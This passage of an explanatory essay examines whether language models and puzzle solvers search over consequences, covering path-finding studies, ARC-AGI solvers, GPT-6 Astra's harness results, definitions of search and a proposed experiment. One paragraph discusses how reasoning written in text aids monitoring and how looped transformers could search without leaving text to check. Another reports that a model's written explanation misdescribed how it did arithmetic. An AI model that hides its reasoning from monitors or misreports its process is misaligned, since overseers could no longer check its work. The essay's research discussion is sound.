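A model passed a level if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so it could still make many mistakes at the highest level it passed. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on only 100 puzzles of each type, so they could have missed a slight ability to solve puzzles at higher levels. They also couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, which might have done better with training.

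Larger models coped much better with extra branches. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at three steps, while every fine-tuned model could. But an enormous increase in size let models learn only two more steps from final answers.

### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Models trained on six-, seven- or eight-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some puzzles of each of those lengths. The models could therefore carry out longer calculations than they could learn by training directly on puzzles of that length.

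The likely reason is that training rewarded only a complete solution. A model that traces three of six connections still can't identify the first stop, so its answer is no better than a guess and training has no partial success to build on. The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the starting point. After that, it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised its training puzzles without learning to solve new ones. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted this sort of obstacle to learning search.

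Other training methods got much further. Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of short and long puzzles, and the models could then handle at least 15 steps in a single pass. Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the backward trace, and these solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. But increasing the small transformer from eight layers to 32 didn't get it to four steps. So the fixed number of layers can't fully explain the low ceilings, which mostly reflect what the models learned.

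The models could still fail to finish a method they had learned. On longer puzzles, many of their wrong answers were a later point on the correct branch, as if they had traced the path backwards and stopped too soon. For one model, such answers made up 95% of errors.

Tracing backwards doesn't require choosing between alternatives, because each stop on a branch has only one connection leading back towards the start. The small transformer's attention concentrated on the correct path, which suggests that it used this method instead of exploring every branch. The puzzle therefore measures how many dependent steps a model can take, and a model could pass without comparing any outcomes. The same limit would presumably apply to any search that needs more dependent steps than the model can take. Real problems also contain clues that these puzzles deliberately leave out, so a model might make more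 progress on them with less tracing.

### Searching in writing

Written reasoning can look a lot like search. In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 6 and 25 to make 93. A model might write "25 × 3 + 6 = 81, too low", then go back and try (25 + 6) × 3.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tested whether checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal cause models to improve. The researchers used a small amount of fine-tuning to teach these habits to models that lacked them, and the models then gained much more from training that rewarded correct answers. Checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown. This is causal evidence, but Countdown is a game of trial and error, and the researchers leave open which habits matter in programming or creative writing.

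On other problems, much of the apparent search is repetition. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined three models on five benchmarks. In 84–89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, typically stating it five to nine times before stopping. Changing an internal signal of a model's confidence made the model more or less likely to backtrack. Going back over an answer may therefore reflect low confidence more than the discovery of a mistake. However, these figures count only complete answers, so a model could have tried and rejected several methods before reaching its first answer.

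*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) examined when models settle on an answer to problems with several solutions. The researchers cut off the written reasoning at different points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. Typically, 90% of the continuations ended in the original answer only once the model was 40% to 80% of the way through its reasoning. The answer was therefore not fixed at the start, and the continuations became noticeably more likely to end in it when the model first tried out a solution. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) similarly found that a model's activity before it starts writing poorly predicts how long its reasoning will be. In two tasks the activity did predict the length, but only because longer questions needed longer answers.

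The text can also misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total at around 92 while separately working out that it ends in 5. When they asked how it got 95, it described adding the digits and carrying the 1. The model can do this sum in a single pass, so its answer doesn't depend on the written explanation. But the models that Xu and colleagues tested couldn't solve a 20-step puzzle without writing down the steps.

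### Where current models search

Search over consequences in language models is clearest in their written reasoning, where a reader can see candidates, predicted results and rejections. When a problem needs more steps than the model can take internally, we can be fairly confident that the writing contributes to the answer. It is much harder to tell how often that contribution is search, because a model also needs to write when it is only carrying out a known procedure, such as tracing a path or tracking a ball shuffled under cups.

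Interventions have shown that some language models choose words within a single pass based partly on words that could come later. Nobody has shown that they also search over consequences within a pass. They may do so undetected, since current methods explain only part of what a network computes, and most of the detailed studies used fairly small models. The tasks studied are also very different from hard, unfamiliar problems. For example, the same method solves every path-finding puzzle, even though the numbers change each time.

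Xu and colleagues see their ceiling as encouraging for safety, because developers can monitor complex reasoning more easily if models have to write it down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses a design that could change that, the looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban networks do. It can take more steps in sequence without writing anything, so a long search inside it would leave no text to check.

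## Search and adaptation on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The same method solves every path-finding puzzle, but nearly every puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now usually called ARC-AGI) has its own rule.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues against measuring intelligence by skill at particular tasks, such as board games, as AI researchers usually do. A developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge, can reach any level of skill at one task, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would handle a different one. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knew and how much practice it had. He built ARC-AGI for this purpose, so it gives only a few examples of each rule and draws on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

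Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 squares on a side. A single rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every square right. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style, with numbers for colours and dots for empty squares:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
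3 . .     . . .     . . .     . . .     . 5 .
. . .  →  . . .     . 4 .  →  . . .     . . .  →  ?
. . .     3 . .     . . .     . 4 .     . 6 .
```

The first example alone suggests that the rule might be to turn the grid upside down. But that would leave the 4 in the second example where it was, so a better guess is that coloured squares fall to the bottom. In the test, a 6 is in the 5's path to the bottom row, which happens in neither example. The 5 could fall until something stops it and land on top of the 6, or it could go to the bottom row regardless and replace the 6. Both rules fit both examples, but most people would try the first because solid objects behave that way.

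### Writing programs and testing them

The best early solvers treated each rule as a short computer program.

1. A programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as flipping the grid, recolouring a shape or letting squares fall.
2. The solver strings these operations together into candidate programs.
3. It runs each program on the first grid of every example and compares the result with the second.
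4. If a program reproduces all the examples, the solver runs it on the test grid and submits the result.

A library of 100 operations allows 100 million programs that are four operations long. A computer that tests a million programs a second can test them all in under two minutes. Testing all the programs of six operations would take nearly 12 days, and testing all those of eight would take more than 300 years.

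One solver of this kind, Icecuber, dates from the first public competition in 2020. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the benchmark, reports that it scored 17.0% on hidden puzzles from the first version and 1.6% on the second. The new puzzles often combine several ideas, so the programs that solve them are longer. Land (2026) recounts in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* that the designers also removed puzzles that blind search solved too easily. This selection partly explains Icecuber's lower score on the second version.

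A language model can propose better programs than blind enumeration does. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and used the examples to choose among them. He solved about half of the public test puzzles he tried. GPT-4o solved only 9.0% of the public puzzles when it answered directly (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*). Greenblatt also wrote elaborate prompts and had the model repair programs that nearly worked, so the number of candidates doesn't explain the whole difference. He never changed the model's weights, so none of the gain came from further training.

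### Training on the puzzle itself

Akyürek and colleagues instead train their model on each puzzle before it answers. The model then writes the answer directly, without writing a program or reasoning first.

1. They hide one of the puzzle's examples, and the model has to predict its second grid from the remaining examples. A puzzle with four examples provides four practice problems of this kind.
2. They flip, rotate and recolour these problems and shuffle the order of the examples, to make up to 250 practice problems.
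3. The model trains briefly on them, changing only a small set of extra weights that belongs to this puzzle.
4. It then answers several flipped or rotated versions of the real test. The researchers undo each transformation and submit the two answers that win a vote.

On 80 puzzles, this method raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 5% to 29%. Without the flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles. When all the puzzles shared one set of extra weights, it solved 24% fewer. This suggests that the model benefited from training on the particular puzzle as well as from more practice at puzzles in general, though training on several puzzles together may also have interfered with its learning.

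They then tested larger models on all 400 public evaluation puzzles from the first version. These results allow a rough division of the credit.

| System | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters, trained beforehand on artificial puzzles | 18.3% |
| Same model, with test-time training and voting | 47.1% |
| A better starting model, with test-time training and voting | 53.0% |
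| The better model, also combined with program search | 61.9% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Test-time training and voting together added 29 percentage points, the better starting model added six, and program search added nine. These gains might have been different if the researchers had added the components in another order. The combined system scored only 47.5% on hidden puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differed more from the training data than the public ones did, and acknowledge that the starting models may already have seen the public puzzles.

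The better starting model came from BARC, a system by Wen-Ding Li and colleagues that also includes a program search. BARC's original network solved 42% of the puzzles that its program search could solve, and 73.5% of them with test-time training. So a network that adapts to a puzzle can often reach the same answer as a program search without proposing or testing any programs.

Adaptation was less useful for explicit calculation. Akyürek and colleagues also tried it on a set of language tasks, where it raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. But on a task that required working out logical expressions step by step, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

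### Choosing among 29 answers

Johan Land, an independent researcher, used large language models without changing their weights. His system collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some answers come from models given the grids as text, some from models given them as images, and others from programs the models write. If the first eight answers mostly agree, the system stops there. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the answers, with the reasoning behind them, and pick two.

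Land analysed 167 tests from the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Submitting the two most common answers to each would have solved 120. The judges' choices solved 127, and in one more case the judges combined parts of several answers to solve a test that every candidate had got wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and 8 on another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate.

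Land's records show that his system failed 39 tests. In 17 of them, the shortlist included a correct answer that the judges did not choose, and in the other 22 it had no correct answer. In one of the 17, water flows downwards in the examples, but the test adds walls that block it. Most of the candidate answers did not account for the walls, and the judges preferred those answers.

Presenting the puzzle to a model in a different form was one way to add correct candidates to the list. On a puzzle that involves magnifying a small region, seven of ten attempts from pictures succeeded, compared with one of eight from text and none of eleven from code. Asking a model to refine its earlier answers made the candidates more alike and lowered the score.

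On hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Land's system scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, which supplies 21 of the system's 29 candidates, scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, for $1.90 per puzzle. Failed calls to overloaded servers probably inflated Land's costs, and his own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle. Even at the lower cost, he paid at least ten times as much for 20 more points. Letting one model think longer added more points per dollar, at least at lower scores. Moving GPT-5.2 from its second-highest setting to its highest added 9.6 points for 51 cents more per puzzle.

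### A network that revises its answer

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and two layers but applies those layers hundreds of times.

1. It starts with the puzzle, a draft answer and a set of working notes, all stored as lists of numbers.
2. It updates the notes six times, using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes.
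3. It uses the notes to revise the draft.
4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times to complete a round, and carries out 16 rounds.

This is equivalent to passing the puzzle through 672 layers. During training, the network gets feedback on its draft after every round, so it learns to improve whatever draft it has.

The Tiny Recursive Model solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI and 7.8% from the second. A network with 27 million parameters that answered in one pass scored 21.0% and 0.0%, but it differed in too many ways for a fair comparison. In a cleaner test, training the Tiny Recursive Model's predecessor to improve its answer over several rounds raised its accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the repeated processing within each round added only about three points. On very difficult sudokus, more repetition within each round raised the Tiny Recursive Model's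 score from 63.2% to 87.4%. Giving it four layers and fewer repetitions reduced that to 79.5%, even though total computation was similar.

Repetition only partly explains the ARC-AGI scores. The network learns a separate code for each puzzle, so it has to train on that puzzle's examples before it can solve the test, a form of test-time training. It also answers 1,000 transformed versions of the puzzle and submits the most common answers. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026), a controlled study of this network and another solver, finds that both pretraining and test-time training matter.

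The network keeps a single draft and never compares it with alternatives, so it does less than a full search. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites one paper that calls the process policy improvement and another that calls it a search.

### Is testing a program search over consequences?

Program search fits part of the definition of search over consequences, since it generates candidates and chooses among them by their results. But the candidates are guesses about a rule, not plans for action, and the solver checks them against answers it already has. In the made-up puzzle, the solver can find out that turning the grid upside down gives the wrong result for the second example, but not what will happen if it submits a particular grid for the test. Program search is closer to the Israeli general's search for an explanation of the airliner's route than to the lieutenant's search for a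 way to secure the woman on the road sign.

Testing programs on the examples seems better described as a search over hypotheses than as a search over consequences. A defender of search could reply that submitting a grid is an action and that a program's success on the examples predicts whether the grid will be right. But on that reading, almost any choice based on evidence would count as search over consequences. Land's judges also compare hypotheses, and they don't predict the result of any action.

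A solver that tries thousands of programs or changes its own weights after seeing a puzzle does more than retrieve a stored answer. These methods show that computing something new can help with a new problem, but that computation doesn't have to involve imagining actions and their outcomes.

### Rising scores and falling costs

In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, announced results for an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that writes long chains of thought. On hidden puzzles from the benchmark's first version, o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. The weights were the same in both cases, so extra computation alone cut failures roughly in half.

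But o3's lower-compute setting had already scored far higher than earlier models. Akyürek and colleagues list o3 at 82.8% on the public puzzles, where GPT-4o scored 9.0%. Longer written reasoning and training probably each account for some of that difference. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about three-quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles.

The second version of the benchmark showed how narrow this success was. At its medium setting, the o3 model that OpenAI later released scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second, where the designers treat scores below 5% as noise. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that average human test-takers scored about 60% on the second version. AI systems reached that score in less than a year.

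| System | Reported | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | 3.0% | – |
| Best entry in the 2025 competition | 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | By February 2026 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Land's system | February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | – |

The competition figures come from ARC Prize, which limits how much computation entrants can use. The last score comes from OpenAI's own table.

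Defenders of search can point to the gains from extra computation. GPT-5.2 solved more puzzles when it thought longer, and o3 solved more when it drew more samples, so their stored responses were not enough, at least for the puzzles they solved only with the extra computation.

However, the fact that a solver needs extra computation one year doesn't show that later solvers will. Land needed 29 candidates and three judges to reach 73%, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 95% seven months later. Land had predicted that better models would narrow the gap between his system and a single model. One would expect this improvement if developers were amortising the work. ARC-AGI-2 comes with 1,000 public training puzzles, and researchers have written programs that generate more, so a rule that was novel in 2019 may differ only slightly from one a recent model was trained on.

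A higher score from a single model also doesn't show that it solved the puzzles without search, because recent models may search in their written reasoning, as Land's system did from outside the model. It's also unclear whether a model that produces a correct grid has learned the underlying rule. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether models that do well on the first version of ARC-AGI can apply each rule to closely related problems or can only produce the required answer.

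### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, a solver plays games on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions, so it has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what it has discovered in harder ways. People can solve all the games, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.50% when the benchmark launched in March 2026.

The scoring penalises wasted moves. If a solver completes the first k of a game's L levels, *Schema* (2026) gives its score as the smaller of

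(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and

Σ l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L).

The sum Σ runs over the completed levels, l is the level's number, h is the number of actions in the human baseline for that level, and a is the number the solver took. In a game with six levels, a solver that completes the first three can score at most 6/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, its score falls to 7%. Trying things out in the game can therefore lower the score sharply, so it helps to predict what a move will do before making it.

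GPT-6 Astra, tested in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game, and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
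| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through the game. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. Models should therefore be compared only on the same harness. On the standard one, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

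The most likely explanation for the difference between the harnesses is that a solver learns how a game works as it plays, and has to work much of it out again if it loses its earlier reasoning. The solver therefore has to build much of its world model for these games after play begins. Training can't explain the difference, because the weights are the same. More computation doesn't explain it either, since at high effort Astra's run with the provider's harness cost less than half as much as its run with the standard one.

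Cost remains a weakness. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the hidden set, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports no ARC-AGI score for it.

Astra solved nearly all the puzzles with the provider's harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that it scored 34 points higher this way than at maximum effort with the standard harness. A model set to "none" can presumably still write out plans between moves, so the setting alone doesn't show that Astra relied on learned responses with little deliberation.

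Astra's notes suggest that it planned at least some of the time. In one game it recorded the position and length of each moving part, then listed the changes to make in order, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". With the provider's harness and maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be difficult for a solver that relied mainly on trial and error in the game.

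The evidence of search is more direct in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened. Across the games, its tools included search algorithms and planners. Astra and its programs together therefore searched over consequences in games whose rules Astra had to discover, without being given a search program.

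It's less clear how far this would extend to harder problems. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit world models, welcomed Astra's. But he cautions in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how the system works or how robust this ability is. ARC Prize's published notes from games without code record the plans Astra chose, but they don't show whether it first compared those plans with others.

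## Which computations count as search, and how to test for it

Whether GPT-6 Astra searches depends on both what happens inside it and what counts as search. People who agree about how a system works can still disagree about whether it searches, and so about whether hard new problems require search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, and give this as one reason it would be hard to tell whether a particular network is one.

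### Three ways to draw the line

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its mechanism, counting a system as one only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective.

Other writers, such as John Wentworth in his broad use of "search", go by *function*, or what the system achieves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked how to classify a network trained to copy a planner almost perfectly. To avoid a definition that depended on the network's inner workings, they looked for three outward signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and doing better with more time to think.

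Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, classifies systems largely by their situation. In selection, a process can try any option, get feedback on it and try another, and only the final choice matters. In control, the system gets one path through the world, and each choice affects what it can do next. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later post, contrasts the missile with a device that would let its user teleport anywhere and back until they found the target.

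Demski describes these as loose clusters, and one system can belong to both. A chess program is a controller because it gets only one chance to play each game, but it selects among many lines of play when it works out a move.

### Hard cases

Suppose a controller runs two heaters in a building with two rooms. Each kilowatt from heater 1 warms room A by 2 degrees and room B by 1 degree. Each kilowatt from heater 2 warms A by 1 degree and B by 3. To warm A by 7 degrees and B by 11, the controller needs x kilowatts from heater 1 and y from heater 2, where

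2x + y = 7 and x + 3y = 11.

Inverting the coefficient matrix gives x = (3 × 7 − 11)/5 = 2 and y = (2 × 11 − 7)/5 = 3. The four coefficients are a world model, and the controller uses them to reach a stated outcome. But the only setting it computes is the one it uses, so it doesn't search in Hubinger's sense. Demski suspects that guided missiles work similarly, using a simple model to track the target and a formula to steer.

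A thermostat only turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. One could still describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down", as *searching for searching for search* points out. A definition based on results can also include it. *Searching for Search* quotes Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances, and a thermostat together with its room fits this well.

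The table applies the three definitions to these systems and to three others from earlier sections.

| Case | Mechanism: explicit search inside? | Function: solves many stated problems? | Situation: selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters set by inverting a matrix | No | Yes, for any reachable temperatures | Control, with no selection inside |
| Thermostat | No | Only one narrow kind | Control |
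| Network trained to imitate a search engine | Unknown until someone looks inside | Yes, where the imitation is good | Control, perhaps with selection inside |
| Solver that stores predictions of future states | Partly | Yes if rewards change, not if connections do | Control, with a small selection inside |
| Step-by-step trial in the real world | No, if the solver only tries things out | Yes, if it can afford enough trials | Selection if trials are free, control if each one counts |

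The solver with stored predictions does only part of a search, because it looks up where each option leads.

Whether the last case is selection or control depends on circumstances outside the solver. A burglar who can try as many combinations as he likes is selecting. If an alarm sounds after three wrong attempts, he is controlling, because each wrong attempt uses up one of the three. This is true even if he goes through the combinations in the same way. Penalising wasted moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does, has a similar effect.

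One commenter on Demski's post points out that a system with a wrong world model may search diligently and still choose plans that fail in reality. Such a system is searching if search is defined by mechanism, but not if it is defined by function.

### What the definitions do to the necessity claim

If "search" means whatever solves a wide range of problems, then solving a wide range of hard, new problems requires search by definition, whether or not the solver predicts anything.

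Broad definitions of the mechanism have a similar problem. To cover every kind of search, *searching for searching for search* defines it as any process that generates sets of options, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends with one action. The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. The post then calls this definition useless because it is too broad to help anyone find search in a network. A commenter on the post suggested that a language model searches whenever it scores every possible next word and picks the most likely one. By that standard, almost every language model searches, even during rote tasks such as reciting the alphabet.

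Defining search as listing complete plans and scoring each one makes the claim false, but only because the definition is so narrow. Under that definition, Wentworth's shopper doesn't search when she chooses a time before choosing a shop. *Searching for Search* argues that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. A chess player, for example, might consider threats that any good plan must deal with before she considers moves. People who solve new problems without listing complete plans may still need to predict consequences.

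Search over consequences falls between these extremes. It allows partial plans and rough evaluations, but the solver must predict the results of more than one possible action, or at least test a candidate and be ready to reject it. Under this definition, the heaters are a counterexample only to the claim that search is logically necessary, because few hard, new problems come with a formula that a solver can invert. The claim that search is necessary in practice could be true or false, so it is worth testing.

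### Five kinds of test

One test is to change the goal or the rules after a solver has learned, as devaluation experiments do with rats. A solver that predicts outcomes should pass. But the heater controller would also pass, since it can put new temperatures or coefficients into its formula. A policy trained on many goals may handle a new one by treating it like similar goals from its training. And a solver that does search will fail if it has no information that the rules have changed. The test is therefore better evidence of what information a solver has about its environment than of whether it compares options.

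**Measuring whether deeper problems need more computation.** A solver that works through consequences should need more steps when those consequences are further ahead, and should benefit from extra time. Bush and colleagues report in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that one Sokoban network solved an additional 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels when given five extra steps before moving. The plan they decoded from its activity also became more accurate during those steps. This is stronger evidence of planning than the extra solutions alone, although a long, fixed procedure would also take time to carry out.

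A lack of improvement is also weak evidence. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that search can make performance worse even when the world model is highly accurate. Search tends to select options that the solver overrates. If 100 options are equally good and the solver's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 points too high on average, and this error grows as the solver considers more options.

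The most direct test is **removing or altering represented futures**, which researchers have done in chess and Sokoban networks. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified 59 groups of units in a Sokoban network that store its planned route. They repeatedly erased what these units had carried over from earlier steps, so the network had to rebuild its plan from the current board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining groups reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route-storing groups.

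So the network uses the stored routes. But erasing a route that a solver had memorized in training would also hurt its performance, so researchers need further evidence of how the network produced the route and whether it evaluated others. Changing the predicted outcome of one option, and then of the alternative, would be more informative than erasing both.

If erasing a suspected plan has no effect, the network may store its plans in a form the researchers didn't look for. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe that seems to detect how safe a chess king is but may be counting pieces. A result on one task also may not apply to another. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, planned its answers to some programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern, and that it sometimes planned towards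 a wrong answer.

One test compares a solver's size with the variety of problems it covers. A small solver that handles an enormous variety of problems can't be storing each answer separately, as Blockhead does, but it could be using a general rule instead of searching.

A large solver may also search. *Searching for Search* explains that a transformer can't send information back to an earlier layer. If its search needs to evaluate positions at several stages, it has to learn a separate copy of the evaluation for each one. The network's size may then come more from these copies than from stored answers.

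A test for search should withhold whole families of problems from training, because testing on new examples of a familiar kind isn't enough. Guez and colleagues tested several networks on unseen Sokoban levels. Their best recurrent network solved 99%, a large network without recurrence solved 96%, and a network whose layers imitate a planning algorithm solved 56%. Success on this test is therefore a poor guide to which network has planning built in.

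Withholding a whole family of problems makes the test harder, but a solver may fail it for reasons unrelated to search. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by strengthening, by a factor of 1.4, the connections that extend its routes, which allowed it to maintain longer ones. Someone who saw only the unmodified network fail on large boards might wrongly conclude that it had memorised small ones.

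The three positions make different predictions for these tests, at least when the problems are hard:

| Test | Search is necessary in practice | Learned responses are enough | Search and learned responses work together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal or rules | Only solvers that work out the new consequences adjust to unfamiliar changes | Solvers adjust by recombining learned responses, given varied enough training | Solvers adjust once they notice that their usual response no longer fits |
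| Increase the depth | New problems need more computation as they get deeper, even after much training | Training removes most of the extra cost, even on new problems | Practice reduces the cost on familiar problems much more than on new ones |
| Erase represented futures | Success on new problems collapses | Success survives, if the solver can learn to do without them | Little changes on familiar problems, but success falls on new ones |
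| Compare size with variety | Compact solvers that cover many new problems turn out to search | Some turn out to use general rules without search | They combine search with a store of learned responses that grows with experience |
| Withhold families of problems | Only solvers that search succeed | Large solvers without search also succeed | Solvers without search fall further behind as the problems become less familiar |

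### An experiment that could separate the positions

Researchers have tried most of these tests separately, but apparently nobody has removed search and learned guidance in turn while controlling how unfamiliar the problems are. Box-pushing puzzles with changeable rules would make this possible.

The designers would write twelve rules, such as "boxes slide until something stops them" or "a box on a button opens a door". Each puzzle would use three of them and show them to the solver as small before-and-after pictures, so that even a new rule came with enough information to predict its effects. Two rules would never appear in training. The other ten can form 120 sets of three, of which training would use 90. That gives four degrees of novelty, fixed before anyone tests a solver:

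- new levels that use one of the 90 trained sets
- levels that use one of the 30 withheld sets of familiar rules
- levels with one new rule (90 sets)
- levels with two new rules (10 sets).

The levels would also contain traps, where a wrong push makes the puzzle unsolvable but the damage becomes visible only 2, 6 or 12 pushes later. A solver would get one attempt at each level, so it couldn't learn by trying pushes and starting again.

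Three solvers would train on the same levels:

1. The *full solver* can make up to 10,000 imaginary pushes before each real one. Software shows it the correct result of each imaginary push. It has learned which pushes to try first and how to judge the resulting positions.
2. The *solver without look-ahead* gets as much computing time but no imaginary pushes. It can move markers around the real board and make notes, as Blockhead does. Researchers would also train versions 10 and 100 times larger, to give stored responses a fair chance.
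3. The *solver without a learned ranking* gets the same imaginary pushes and judges positions in the same way, but it chooses which pushes to try by a general recipe. For instance, it could ignore the walls and prefer pushes that bring a box closer to its target.

The ranking matters because of the limit of 10,000 imaginary pushes. With four possible pushes at each of 12 steps, trying every sequence takes about 22 million imaginary pushes. If a good ranking cuts the options to two at each step, it takes only 8,190.

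The results that matter most would come from levels with new rules and deep traps:

| Position | Solver without look-ahead | Solver without a learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search is necessary, and a general search procedure does most of the work | Fails at every size | Nearly matches the full solver |
| Learned responses are enough | Catches up with the full solver as it gets larger | Falls behind, or does no better than the solver without look-ahead |
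| Search and learned responses work together | Keeps up on familiar rules but falls behind as the rules become less familiar | Also falls well behind the full solver |

The last row is consistent with search being necessary, since both solvers would be missing something important, but it would count against the stronger idea that a general search procedure can succeed with little learned guidance. If the full solver also failed on most levels with new rules, the experiment would be inconclusive, and the designers would have to make the levels easier.

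The solver without look-ahead might learn to search anyway. It could simulate pushes by putting a marker where a box would be after one push, then moving another marker to where the next push would take it. Researchers would need to check whether the markers track future box positions and whether moving a marker changes the solver's choice. If both are true, the solver no longer tests what learned responses can achieve alone, but it would be good evidence that training tends to produce search even when the designers try to leave it out.
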